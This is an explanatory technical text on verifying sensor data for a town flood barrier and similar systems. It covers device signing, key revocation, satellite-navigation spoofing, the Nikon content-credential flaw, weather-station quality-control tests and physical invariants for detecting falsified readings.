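A secure element will sign a false value if the gauge's own software gives it one. Secure boot makes it harder to load software that would do this. When the device starts, code fixed in the hardware checks the signature on the next program before running it, and that program does the same for the one after. Remote attestation lets a verifier elsewhere check which software the device loaded. A protected part of the device signs a hash of that software together with a fresh random number from the verifier. The verifier then compares the hash with those of approved versions.

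Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it behaves well. Husain and Nguyen built two programs that processed photographs on a server. Both passed the same attestation checks and returned identical files for all 27 test pictures, but one also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes per picture, enough to reconstruct a small version of the picture almost perfectly. The researchers had approved both programs themselves, so both were certain to pass, and they did not test Apple's real servers. They were studying privacy, but the same limit applies to the gauge. If an insider gets a program approved that subtracts 30 cm from every level, attestation will confirm each day that the gauge is running it. The people who approve a program therefore have to examine what it does, which is easier if it is short and outsiders can rebuild it from published source code.

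Someone with access to the device can also feed false data into the connection between the sensor and the signing chip, and the chip will sign it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a way to protect this connection in cameras. The image sensor and the main processor first prove their identities to each other, and the sensor then attaches an authentication code to every packet or frame. The processor can still change the picture after checking the code.

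Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026), in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*, make the signature inside the sensor chip, so the data don't cross a connection before they are signed. The chip signs data as it generates them, according to IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), an account from one of the research institutes involved. The headline of PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) overstates the result, because the chip would also sign a recording of a staged scene.

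Apple's camera sensor also signs its own data. In the reference mode, it starts up securely, signs the raw pixels immediately after capture and prevents its own firmware from changing them. Turning the raw pixels into a viewable picture changes the bytes and invalidates the signature, so Apple sends the signed original to attested servers, which check it, process it and sign the result. The gauge has a simpler version of this problem if it signs a raw voltage that the town must convert into millimetres. If the town keeps the signed voltage with the converted value, anyone can repeat the conversion.

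### Enrolling, replacing and revoking keys

The receiver's checks rely on a register that links the public key of device 17 to the gauge on the town quay. Creating that link is called enrolment. Ideally the device generates its own key pair, so that the secret key never exists anywhere else. Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple's sensors do this on the factory line, and that Apple certifies only the public key. Apple also signs a record that matches each sensor to its phone's security chip.

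A genuine device can still be in the wrong place. *Toward Sensor Measurement Reliability in Blockchains* describes a system for refrigerated parcels in which the manufacturer certifies each sensor and the shipper registers in advance which sensor travels with which parcel. The system accepts a sensor only if both records match. These checks would not have caught the miscalibrated vane on the Lion Air aircraft, because it was the correct part in the correct position. Before enrolling a sensor, a technician should therefore compare it with a reference instrument as well as check its identity.

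Replacing keys regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen key is useful. The gauge can generate a new key pair and sign the new public key with the old secret key. But a thief with the old secret key can do the same, so the register should also require approval from someone else, such as the technician who services the gauge.

Revoking a key withdraws it before it expires. Suppose a thief copies the gauge's key on 1 May and the town finds out on 1 June. All readings dated May are suspect. Readings dated April are suspect too, because the thief can write any date into a message before signing it. The town can keep relying on the April readings only if something beyond the thief's control, such as an independent timestamp or a signed checkpoint of a log, shows that they existed before May.

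### Satellite navigation and the limits of authentic messages

For decades, civil satellite navigation signals had no authentication at all, and their format is public, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. A receiver works out its position from the positions that the satellites broadcast and the time their signals take to arrive. For each satellite *i*, it solves

*ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb*

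where *ρᵢ* is the apparent distance to the satellite, *sᵢ* the satellite's position, *x* the receiver's position, *b* the error of the receiver's clock and *c* the speed of light. The three coordinates of *x* and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A spoofer sends imitations strong enough for the receiver to follow them instead of the real signals. Shifting one signal by a millionth of a second changes the apparent distance by 300 metres. The receiver may also calculate a false time, which can disrupt power grids and banks that set their clocks by satellite.

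Poland reported 2,732 cases of satellite-navigation interference in January 2025, up from around 1,900 in October 2023, according to the European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025). Lithuania recorded more than 1,000 in one month, 22 times more than in June 2024. These figures combine spoofing with jamming, which drowns out the signals, so they do not measure how often spoofing gave receivers a false position.

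Since 24 July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered OSNMA, a defence against forged navigation data, as an operational service. The satellites send data too slowly to attach a full digital signature to every message, so OSNMA uses short authentication codes. A satellite sends its data and a code made with a key that is still secret. About half a minute later it sends the key, and the receiver can check the code. The keys form a chain in which hashing each new key gives the previous one, and a digital signature authenticates the start of the chain. Receivers can therefore check the codes without keeping a secret.

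Once a key is public, however, anyone can use it to make valid codes. The receiver therefore needs its own roughly correct clock to check that the data arrived before the key was released. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) shows that an attacker who can shift this clock can make a recorded signal look current. The Commission's claim that OSNMA receivers can reject replayed signals thus depends on the clock, and a receiver that sets its clock from an unprotected source loses much of this protection.

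OSNMA authenticates the satellite's data, including *sᵢ*, but not the arrival time from which the receiver calculates *ρᵢ*, even with a correct clock. Suppose someone picks up the genuine signals at a depot and immediately re-broadcasts them to a lorry 40 km away. The journey adds the same delay to every signal, so the receiver includes it in its clock error *b* and calculates the position of the depot. The delay is only about 0.13 milliseconds, which is too short for a clock check that works in seconds to detect.

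This matters for lorries because their tachographs log positions as well as driving and rest times, and a haulier may gain from falsifying those positions. All newly registered lorries and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The centre says OSNMA helps receivers identify data that fails authentication but does not prevent spoofing.

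Galileo is preparing a further service that authenticates the ranging signal itself. The satellites encrypt the rapid code pattern that receivers use to measure arrival times, as the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains. Users download locked sections of the pattern, unlock them with OSNMA keys that the satellites release later, and look for the pattern in the signal they recorded. A spoofer cannot generate the pattern in advance, but someone who relays the live signal can still delay it, so a vehicle still needs other evidence of its position, such as its wheel speed and motion sensors. Internal testing with encrypted signals began in December 2025, and the programme aims to encrypt the signals on all but three early satellites by the end of 2026.

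### Signed photographs and the Nikon Z6III

Content credentials apply signatures to photographs. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the camera hashes the picture, combines the hash with details of the capture and signs the result. A certificate links the signing key to the manufacturer. Viewing software recomputes the hash and checks the signature and certificate. Editing programs can add their own signed entries. ONVIF, an industry body for security equipment, has released a near-final standard for signing surveillance video, according to *ONVIF media signing add-on for IP security products*.

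Nikon added content credentials to its Z6III camera with a software update on 27 August 2025. Nikon explained that photographers requested a certificate through its online service and loaded it onto the camera. Within days, Adam Horshack, a member of a photography forum, found a way to obtain a valid signature for a picture the camera had not taken, without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. According to Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the camera can merge several exposures into one, and it accepted a file from another camera without credentials as one of them. It then signed the merged picture.

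The signature correctly showed that the Z6III had produced the file, but viewers would have taken it to mean that the camera had photographed the scene. The same problem can arise with any device that combines data, such as a data logger that averages several gauges. The device should check the origin of each input, and its signature should cover a list of those sources.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and later told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Honest photographers lost their credentials too. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that pictures with those certificates could no longer serve as proof of origin.

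PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) described how Horshack's pictures still passed in the available checking tools, because the tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. With that check switched on, the pictures failed. When a manufacturer revokes a key, the revocation has no effect until receivers check for it, so that check belongs in the second step of the gauge's procedure.

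Apple's system allows more selective revocation. It can withdraw a single photograph or everything from one sensor, according to company text quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). All finished pictures carry the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone. The tradeoff is that everyone who checks a picture has to rely on Apple's servers and its revocation decisions.

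Selective revocation helps only once someone has found the fraud. A photograph of a screen showing a fake scene can pass every cryptographic check, because light from the screen did reach the sensor. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported that developers raised this objection soon after Apple published its design. Apple also uses a private AI model to check whether the raw data looks like the output of its sensors, but Gregory notes that the company has not specified whether the model checks for pictures of screens.

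### What signatures change at the flood barrier

A valid signature lets the town conclude that the gauge on the quay produced the value within the last two minutes, provided the key is well protected, the software is sound, the enrolment is correct and the time checks pass. The value may still be wrong, for instance because mud has blocked the gauge.

Signatures would still change the ranking of the barrier's inputs. If each rain gauge signs its own readings, the weather company that relays them can no longer alter them. The company still produces the forecast and can set it to zero, but a zero forecast alone would not keep the barrier open.

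The company can also withhold the gauges' readings. If the barrier's program treats missing rain readings as no rain, this lowers the prediction by 0.35 m and keeps the barrier open without any forged signatures. The program therefore has to treat missing readings as unknown. The town river level stays at the top of the ranking because one person can still disturb that gauge before it signs the reading.

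## Checking a reading against limits and its own history

If mud blocks the river gauge, the gauge sends the same level hour after hour, so the readings may reveal the fault even though a signature cannot. Weather and ocean services use numerical rules to detect such signs. Each rule needs only the new reading, earlier readings from the same sensor and a limit.

Most of the numbers below come from three sources. *Use of Climate Data to Further Enhance Quality Assurance of Oklahoma Mesonet* (Hall, Morgan and colleagues) describes the checks on a network of automatic weather stations that collects more than 700,000 readings a day. *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations* (Zahumenský, 2004) proposed rules to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The third source is a manual of 13 tests for seawater temperature and salinity, part of the QARTOD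 series from America's ocean observing system (IOOS, 2020). All these limits are starting points. Hall and colleagues recommend theirs only for Oklahoma, and limits for seawater do not suit air, which warms and cools much faster.

### Eight tests in order

The order of the tests matters because later tests rely on earlier ones. For example, a test for sudden jumps is meaningless if the two readings are in different units or in the wrong sequence. In the rules below, *xₜ* is the newest reading and *xₜ₋₁* is the one before it.

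A format check accepts a message only if it has the expected length and fields, such as exactly 128 characters in the IOOS manual's example. The check catches garbled messages but not a wrong unit. On a 10 °C day, a thermometer set to Fahrenheit sends 50, which is a well-formed number and a possible air temperature in Celsius. The message or the device's entry in the register therefore has to include the unit, and a technician should confirm it at installation.

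Timestamps must increase from one reading to the next, and the gaps between them should match the sensor's schedule. *ChainGuards* (Aguincha, Eisa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to deliveries. In its trial with Portuguese cherries, one load appeared to travel from Fundão to Porto in an hour and 45 minutes. That was too fast, so someone probably logged the departure late. A clock that is always an hour slow passes this test because its timestamps are still in order and correctly spaced. Only a comparison with the receiver's clock reveals the error.

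The simplest numerical check rejects a reading *xₜ* unless it falls within the instrument's range, *L* ≤ *xₜ* ≤ *U*. Zahumenský suggests −80 to +60 °C for air temperature, and IOOS gives −2.5 to 40 °C as an example for seawater. These limits catch broken wires and similar faults that send a reading to the end of the scale, but they miss all errors that leave the reading within the limits.

A climate range uses the same formula with narrower limits, which in Oklahoma are the highest and lowest values on record for that site and month. On 1 October 2007, a soil probe at Eufaula reported 5.1, −26.6 and −30.0 °C within 75 minutes. All three values lie inside Zahumenský's general range for soil, −50 to +50 °C, but below the site's October minimum of 7.161 °C. The staff later rejected all the probe's data from 45 minutes before the first flag onward, so the test had missed the start of the fault.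 The test can also flag correct readings. In August 2007 the air at Kenton was hotter than the station's August maximum of 37.02 °C, and the staff had to raise the limit. The equivalent in a factory is a separate range for each operating state, since zero flow is correct when the pump is off but a warning sign when it is on.

The step test flags a reading if |*xₜ* − *xₜ₋₁*| > *s*. For air temperature, Zahumenský suggests a limit of 2 °C between samples ten seconds apart and 3 °C between one-minute values. The Oklahoma network once allowed changes of up to 10 °C in five minutes in either direction. Thirteen years of data showed that real temperatures could fall by 9 °C in that time but rarely rose by more than 6 °C, so the network now has separate limits for rises and falls.

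After a jump, the test cannot tell which of the two readings is wrong. Under Zahumenský's rule for ten-second samples, the station leaves the suspect sample out of its average but still compares the next sample with it. If the temperature goes from 17 to 21 °C and stays there, only the first sample at 21 °C gets a flag. The alternative is to compare each reading with the last accepted one, but then a genuine jump could lock the sensor out for hours. IOOS adds a test for single spikes, which waits for one more reading and compares the middle one with the average of its neighbours:

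|*xₜ₋₁* − (*xₜ₋₂* + *xₜ*)/2| > 3 °C

A difference above 3 °C makes the reading suspect, and one above 8 °C makes it a failure. This test may miss an error that lasts for two or more readings.

A stuck-value test flags a sensor if its highest and lowest readings in a period differ by less than a set amount, which for air temperature Zahumenský puts at 0.1 °C in 60 minutes. IOOS marks a reading as suspect when the last three are equal to within 0.05 °C, and as failed when the last five are. The IOOS test suits readings taken some time apart, but a thermometer reporting every minute on a calm night would fail it constantly. Some quantities do stay constant, such as the temperature of ground under melting snow, which stays at 0 °C, so Zahumenský makes an exception for it. Readings from a sensor wrapped in seaweed may still change a little, so IOOS also has a slower test that looks for less than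 0.5 °C of variation in twelve hours. None of these tests catches a replayed recording, because it varies as naturally as the original did.

The test for missing data compares the number of usable readings with the number expected. It belongs after the range and step tests because the readings they reject also count as missing. Zahumenský requires two-thirds of the samples, or four out of six, before a station may calculate a one-minute temperature. IOOS also runs a simpler check before the other tests, which fails a sensor that has sent nothing for, say, an hour. Even when the percentage of usable readings is high, an important one may be missing. A day with half an hour missing is 98 per cent complete, but that half hour may contain the day's maximum.

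Slow drift comes last because it takes the longest record to find. A thermometer that gains 0.01 °C a day is 3.65 °C too warm after a year without ever taking a step that a test would notice. One remedy is to add up small residuals (the differences between readings and predictions) until they become conspicuous. A cumulative sum does this with

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *rₜ* − *k*)

where *rₜ* is the residual and *k* an allowance for ordinary error, and it raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. With *k* = 0.5 °C and *h* = 5 °C, a constant residual of 0.8 °C adds 0.3 each time and sets off the alarm at the 17th reading. A residual of 0.4 °C never does. A second sum with the signs reversed finds drift in the other direction.

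The allowance matters because, without one, small harmless errors in a sensor's readings would add up over months and eventually raise a false alarm. *ChainGuards* has a cumulative rule with no allowance, which multiplies each excess above 4 °C by its duration and raises an alert at 30 degree-minutes. In the paper's worked example, two slightly warm readings bring the total to 15, four cool readings leave it there, and a single reading of 6 °C then takes it to 35. *ChainGuards* presents the rule as a way to detect sustained warmth, but it measures total exposure above 4 °C during the journey. That is sensible for cherries, which do not recover from warming, but unsuitable for checking a sensor.

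Choosing the source of the prediction is harder. A prediction based on the sensor's own recent average drifts along with the sensor, while one based on the seasonal average makes a warm spring look like drift. Zahumenský calls the standard deviation (the typical spread of the readings), together with the stuck-value test, a very good tool for finding long-term drift. But an error that grows slowly adds almost the same amount to every reading in an hour and leaves their spread unchanged, so these checks find drift only if the sensor also becomes slower to respond. IOOS more convincingly warns that automatic real-time checks most likely cannot detect drift at all. Finding it usually takes a reference instrument or a recently calibrated replacement.

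### The step limits and the Paris jump

On 15 April 2026 the temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes. Both values are normal for April, so the range tests would have passed them. A step test might have flagged the rise, depending on how it was spread over the twelve minutes. The news reports do not give this detail, so the table below covers two cases, a steady rise of 0.42 °C a minute and a jump of 5 °C between two consecutive readings.

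NOAA, America's weather agency, applies its *MADIS Meteorological Surface Quality Control Checks* to surface data from many networks. They limit changes in air temperature to 35 °F (19.4 °C) per hour. *Quality control of 10-min air temperature data at RMI* (Bertrand, Gonzalez Sotelino and Journée, 2013) describes how the Belgian weather service checks changes over ten minutes and over one, three and six hours. The service flags any change larger than 99.9 per cent of those in several years of its own data.

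| Rule | Limit | Steady rise | Single jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahumenský, ten-second samples | 2 °C | No flag (0.07 °C) | Flag |
| Zahumenský, one-minute values | 3 °C | No flag (0.42 °C) | Flag |
| Hall and colleagues, five-minute values | 6 °C for a rise | No flag (2.1 °C) | No flag |
| IOOS, made for seawater | 3 standard deviations of the past 25 hours | No flag on an ordinary day | No flag on an ordinary day |
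| NOAA, change over a full hour | 19.4 °C | No flag (5 °C) | No flag |
| NOAA, twelve-minute change scaled up to an hour | 19.4 °C | Flag (25 °C) | Flag |
| Bertrand and colleagues, ten-minute values | 99.9th percentile of past changes | Probably a flag (up to 4.2 °C) | Probably a flag |

In the IOOS row, an "ordinary day" means the temperature swings smoothly by 10 °C between night and afternoon, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 °C and a limit of about 10.6 °C. The verdict on the Belgian method is an inference, because Bertrand and colleagues do not publish their limits in degrees. The steady rise would pass only if changes of that size occurred in more than one in a thousand ten-minute intervals, or about once a week, which is unlikely in a climate like that of Belgium or Paris.

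The smaller jump on 6 April, about 4 °C, gives the same results. If it also took twelve minutes, its rate would be 36 °F per hour, just above NOAA's limit.

Most of the published limits would therefore have missed a steady rise. They are meant to catch broken sensors without flagging real weather at any hour of the year, so they have to be wide. The Paris readings were strange because they rose abruptly in the evening, when the air should have been cooling. The Oklahoma network already sets separate limits for rises and falls. Setting them by hour of the day as well would produce a much lower limit for rises after sunset.

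### Setting a tolerance from clean data

The Belgian method also works for the flood barrier, whose existing check accepts a river level up to 0.80 m below the previous reading. Suppose the town has a year of one-minute readings from the gauge. The town's engineer first removes readings taken during known faults and maintenance visits. (The Oklahoma system automatically sets aside readings taken while a technician was at the station.) The engineer then calculates the roughly 525,600 changes from one minute to the next and sorts the falls by size.

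Next the town decides how many false alarms it will accept. If it accepts one a month, twelve falls in the year may exceed the tolerance, so the tolerance is the thirteenth-largest fall. Suppose that fall is 4 cm. A single false reading could then lower the predicted peak by only 4 cm, far less than the 30 cm needed to keep the barrier open in the earlier example. But a false level that sinks by 4 cm every minute passes 30 cm in eight minutes, which is why the Belgian service also checks changes over several hours. The engineer should also count the alarms in a different year's data, because the tolerance was chosen to give an acceptable number in the first year's.

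A common shortcut is to set the tolerance at three standard deviations. If the changes followed a normal distribution, 0.27 per cent of them would exceed it, or about four a day for a sensor that reports every minute. River levels and temperatures usually change little but occasionally change a lot, so the real number is often higher. Counting past changes avoids assumptions about their distribution.

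Setting the tolerance from past readings does not solve the problem of rare events. If the town's year of readings contained no flood, the next flood may exceed the tolerance, and the check will then flag correct readings just when the barrier needs them. Martinez, Fiebrich and Shafer report in *The Value of a Quality Assurance Meteorologist* that some of the most interesting weather in Oklahoma fails many of the automated tests. The past readings must also be free of errors. Thirteen undetected false drops of half a metre would have been enough to set the town's tolerance at half a metre.

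### Why most flags are false

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Take 200 sensors that each report once a minute, which makes 288,000 readings a day. If a test wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of good readings, it produces 288 false flags. If one reading in 100,000 is bad, there are about 2.9 bad readings a day, and a test that catches 90 per cent of them finds 2.6. Of roughly 291 flags, fewer than 1 per cent are real. In general,

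share of flags that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of readings that are bad, *d* the share of bad readings that the test catches, and *f* the share of good readings that it flags.

Even if the test caught every bad reading, just under 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent, with detection still at 90 per cent, raises that share to about 8 per cent. A wider tolerance can cut false alarms this far, but it also lets more bad readings through. If detection fell to 60 per cent, nearly 6 per cent of flags would still be correct.

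The calculation treats every reading as a separate event, but real faults come in runs. At one bad reading in 100,000, the 200 sensors produce about 1,050 bad readings a year, and a single sensor stuck for 17.5 hours would account for all of them. A thunderstorm can also set off dozens of false flags within minutes. Grouping the flags from one sensor and one episode into a single alarm leaves staff far less to check.

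If someone deletes flagged readings, false flags remove valid data as well as wasting time. Durre, Menne and colleagues (2010) designed 19 automated tests for daily climate records that researchers use to study extremes, and aimed to flag few real events. Losing genuine extremes harms a model trained on the data just as it harms a climate study.

### The same checks in a machine-learning pipeline

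Data usually moves through a machine-learning pipeline as a table, with a row for each moment and a column for each input. A schema replaces the format and range checks by listing the columns, their types, units and allowed values, and whether they may be empty. Engineers can write a schema with the open-source tools Great Expectations and Pandera, while TensorFlow Data Validation can draft one from the training data and check later batches against it. The open-source tool Evidently compares the distributions of old and new data.

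The meaning of a data column can change while its type stays the same. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at an American particle physics laboratory whose control system manages more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings. The laboratory timestamps data in at least five ways, and a signal can appear either as a raw whole number or in physical units. The paper recommends defining what each value measures, whether its timestamp marks the start, middle or end of the measurement, what state the accelerator was in and how to unpack the data. It also proposes storing a hash of the calibration constants and operating mode. If the hash changes, a shift in the readings may come from a new setting rather than the beam.

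Each sensor needs its own limit on the rate of missing values, because if one of 200 sensors stops reporting for a day, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point. Missing values also have to be counted before any step that fills gaps with zeros or averages, since filled gaps no longer register as missing. Automatic cleaning can hide real events. *ChainGuards* removes statistical outliers and smooths the remaining data before it checks the temperature limits, so it might remove a short, real warm spell in a lorry.

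Miceli and colleagues also recommend monitoring whether live inputs, and the model's predictions, stay statistically consistent with the data used to build the model. A common way to compare one column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value *x*, it takes the share of readings at or below *x* in the training data and in the live data, and finds the largest gap between the two:

*D* = max |*F*live(*x*) − *F*train(*x*)|

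For a day of 1,440 readings and a much larger training set, the usual limit is about 1.36/√1,440, or 0.036. Falsifying 30 of those readings can move any share by at most 30/1,440, or 0.021. If the day otherwise matches the training data, the batch passes, even though 30 minutes of false readings is more than enough to change the daily maximum.

The test also does not account for the order of the readings. Swapping the noon and midnight temperatures leaves *D* unchanged, and a copy of old data can pass because it has the expected distribution. Separate tests on each column also cannot detect unlikely combinations, such as heavy rain on a day when the river falls.

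Genuine data often fails a distribution test. The usual limit assumes independent readings, but a temperature is nearly the same as it was a minute before. One day in April also never covers the range of a whole year. Engineers can compare April with earlier Aprils, or raise the limit until ordinary days pass. If they raise it to 0.1, up to 144 false readings, almost two and a half hours' worth, can pass in a day that otherwise matches the training data. The test is therefore better at finding a changed unit or a new type of sensor, which affects a whole batch, than at finding a few false readings.

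## Checking readings against other sensors and the laws of physics

Readings that show a river falling during heavy rain are suspicious, even when the level and the rainfall are each normal for the season. Detecting this requires a check that covers more than one sensor. Such a check can compare sensors that measure the same thing, or use a physical law that links different quantities, such as the flow into a tank and its water level.

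### Taking the middle reading

The flood barrier's program already compares its rain gauges by using the median of five readings. Suppose the gauges read 33, 34, 35, 36 and 38 mm, so the median is 35 mm. If someone sets the two highest readings to zero, the sorted readings become 0, 0, 33, 34 and 35 mm. The median is then 33 mm, which is still a reading from a gauge that wasn't tampered with. The mean would have fallen from 35.2 to 20.4 mm.

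The median of 2*f* + 1 readings lies between the lowest and highest correct readings if at most *f* of the readings are false. When the readings are sorted, *f* of them come before the median and *f* after it. The median can't be higher than every correct reading, because at least *f* + 1 readings are correct and only *f* come before it. It can't be lower than every correct reading for the same reason. Tolerating one false sensor therefore takes three sensors, one more than the number of angle-of-attack vanes on the Boeing 737 MAX.

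Only sensors that report count towards this number. If two of the five rain gauges stop reporting, the median of the other three withstands one false reading, so someone who can jam two gauges has to falsify only two more. The median also gives weak protection when correct readings differ widely. In a thunderstorm, the correct readings from gauges spread over a valley may range from 5 to 60 mm, and two false zeros can pull the median down to the lowest correct reading that remains.

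Shared causes do more damage than either of these. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false reading 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least two are false at once only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If ice or a failing power supply also makes all three false together 0.1 per cent of the time, the median can be wrong about 0.13 per cent of the time, more than four times as often. Going from three sensors to five cuts the rate from independent errors to about 0.001 per cent but leaves the rate from shared errors at 0.1 per cent.

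A shared password, installer or calibration workshop could let one person falsify several sensors' readings, which makes it a common point of failure like the weather company's feed at the flood barrier. To find *f*, an engineer should therefore count these points of access rather than the sensors.

### The Paris station and its neighbours

Weather stations several kilometres apart do not measure the same air, so a comparison between them first has to correct for their usual differences. It can predict the temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport as

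*ŷ* = median of (*xⱼ* + *dⱼ*)

where *xⱼ* is the temperature at neighbouring station *j* and *dⱼ* is how much warmer the airport usually is than that station at the same hour and season.

Suppose three neighbouring stations had read 16.2, 17.0 and 16.5 °C on the evening of 15 April, and the airport's reading usually differs from theirs by 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2 °C. Adding these differences gives 16.7, 16.6 and 16.7 °C, so the prediction for the airport is 16.7 °C. The airport reported 21.9 °C, which gives a residual of 5.2 °C. The real neighbours would probably have given a similar residual, since Bubblemaps found no other station in the area with the same spike.

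Unlike a step limit, the neighbour comparison depends only on how far the station's reading ended up from the others, not on how fast the temperature rose. With a tolerance of 3 °C, it would also have flagged the smaller jump on 6 April.

The comparison can also flag stations whose readings are correct. A storm front moving at 30 km/h takes half an hour to cover 15 km, and during that time the stations on either side of it correctly report different conditions. Waiting half an hour before acting on a flag removes many of these false alarms. That delay is acceptable for settling a bet on the day's maximum, but too long for a pilot about to take off.

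The betting contracts named one station, so an alarm could only have delayed payment while someone investigated. If the contracts had used the median of five stations around Paris, someone would have had to heat the air at three of them to control the result.

Comparing instruments within the airport station would not have raised an alarm. Warming air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity, and going from 16.9 to 21.9 °C lowers it by about a quarter, for example from 60 to 44 per cent. The humidity at the station did fall sharply, so the thermometer and humidity sensor readings were consistent with each other and with physics. This makes a broken thermometer or an edited temperature less likely, but it does not show whether the weather or a nearby heat source warmed the air.

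### A tank and a pump

The link between temperature and humidity is an invariant, a relation between measurements that holds whenever a process runs normally. Industrial plants have many invariants, because water that leaves one pipe must go somewhere else.

Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, derive the best-known one for a water tank. A tank with vertical walls and a base of area *A* holds a volume *V* = *Ah* when the water stands at height *h*. Water hardly compresses, so the volume changes only by what flows in and out:

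*dV/dt* = *Q*in − *Q*out

Since *A* is constant, this becomes

*A* · *dh/dt* = *Q*in − *Q*out

and over a short interval Δ*t* the level should change by (*Q*in − *Q*out)Δ*t*/*A*. The residual is the measured change minus this prediction.

A second rule compares a pump's state with the reading from the flow meter downstream. A running pump moves roughly its normal flow and a stopped pump moves none, so the residual is the measured flow minus the normal flow if the pump is on, and the measured flow if it is off. The check has to skip readings taken while the pump starts or stops, because the flow takes a moment to adjust.

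In this example, water flows into a tank at 2.4 m³ an hour and out at 1.2 m³ an hour. The net inflow of 1.2 m³ an hour, or 0.02 m³ a minute, raises the level by 10 mm a minute because the tank's base is 2 m². The tolerance is 3 mm. In the table, someone has replaced the true level reading with a constant one so that the control program keeps the inlet open.

| Minute | Predicted rise | Honest level | Residual | Falsified level | Residual |
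|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 600 mm | – | 600 mm | – |
| 1 | 10 mm | 611 mm | +1 mm | 600 mm | −10 mm |
| 2 | 10 mm | 620 mm | −1 mm | 600 mm | −10 mm |
| 3 | 10 mm | 630 mm | 0 mm | 600 mm | −10 mm |

If the tank is one metre high, it overflows after 40 minutes, but the alarm comes after one minute. The weather services' stuck-value tests would have taken longer, and a falsified level that fluctuated slightly would have passed them. It would still have failed the check used here, because it would not have risen as predicted.

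A residual of −10 mm does not show which reading is wrong. If the level reading were correct and the inflow meter read 1.2 m³ an hour too high, the residual would be the same. The second rule helps here. Suppose the inlet valve normally passes 2.4 m³ an hour when open and the outlet pump moves 1.2 when running. Both meters match those values, so the level sensor is most likely wrong. The arithmetic cannot show whether dirt or an intruder caused the error. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Abshari and Sridhar, 2025), a survey of detection methods, treats faults and attacks together because separating them during an incident is often impractical.

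Someone who wants to hide the frozen level could also lower the inflow reading to 1.2 m³ an hour, which brings the tank's residual to zero. The valve rule then has a residual of −1.2 m³ an hour, unless the valve's reported state is false too. When rules share readings, someone therefore has to falsify more readings together. But Ahmed and Zhou point out that model-based checks fail if all the sensors and actuators (the pumps, valves and other devices that act on the process) are under attack. Replaying a complete recording of an earlier day also satisfies every rule, so the plant still needs the freshness checks on its messages.

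Ahmed and Zhou propose identifying each sensor by its noise, for cases where someone controls many sensors' messages. Small manufacturing differences give each sensor its own pattern of random error, and in tests at working water facilities a machine-learning program identified sensors with 90 to 97 per cent accuracy. The method needs a block of readings for each decision, so it is slower than a residual test. It also cannot detect someone disturbing the water while leaving the genuine sensor in place.

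### Where the rules come from

An engineer can write invariants from a plant's design drawings, which show how its parts connect. Adepu and Mathur (2016), in *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*, did this for one part of a plant and coded a single invariant into its controller. They then ran three types of stealthy attack meant to overflow a tank or reduce output. They found difficulties in running even this one check in an operating plant. A large plant needs many invariants, each written by someone who understands the equipment.

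Software can instead mine rules from records of normal operation. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that turns the data into simple statements, such as "the valve is open" or "the level is above 800 mm". The program looks for groups of statements that are often true at the same time. It then splits each group into a condition and a consequence, and keeps the rule only if the consequence was true every time the condition was. This produces far more rules than engineers write by hand. *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a mining method that takes into account how readings change over time.

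Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, mine the two kinds of rule derived above. They built them to screen training data, but also scored them on recorded attacks. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Take a record free of attacks and set aside 15 per cent of it for finding rules and another 15 per cent for setting tolerances.
2. For each pump or valve, check whether its on and off states split a flow meter's readings into distinct, narrow groups. If they do, keep the pair as a rule.
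3. For each tank, fit the change in level to the plant's flow meters, with a penalty for using many of them. Keep the equation if it explains at least 60 per cent of the variation.
4. Calculate each rule's residuals on the second 15 per cent, find the 99.9th percentile of their absolute size, and multiply it by 1.5 to get the tolerance.

For example, if only one clean row in a thousand has a residual above 2 mm, the tolerance is 1.5 times that, or 3 mm. Without the factor of 1.5, a rule checked every five seconds would raise about 17 false flags a day. The factor also allows for conditions missing from the short clean record, but it lets someone falsify readings by a larger amount without being flagged.

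No method of this kind can tell a law of physics from a pattern in how the plant is usually run. Nijsse and colleagues illustrate their pump rule with a recorded attack in which someone switched off a pump. The standby pump took over, so water kept flowing while the first pump was off, which broke the rule. Judging by their description, every reading was true. A planned switch to the standby pump would break the rule too. An engineer with the drawings would have written the rule as "water flows if either pump is running".

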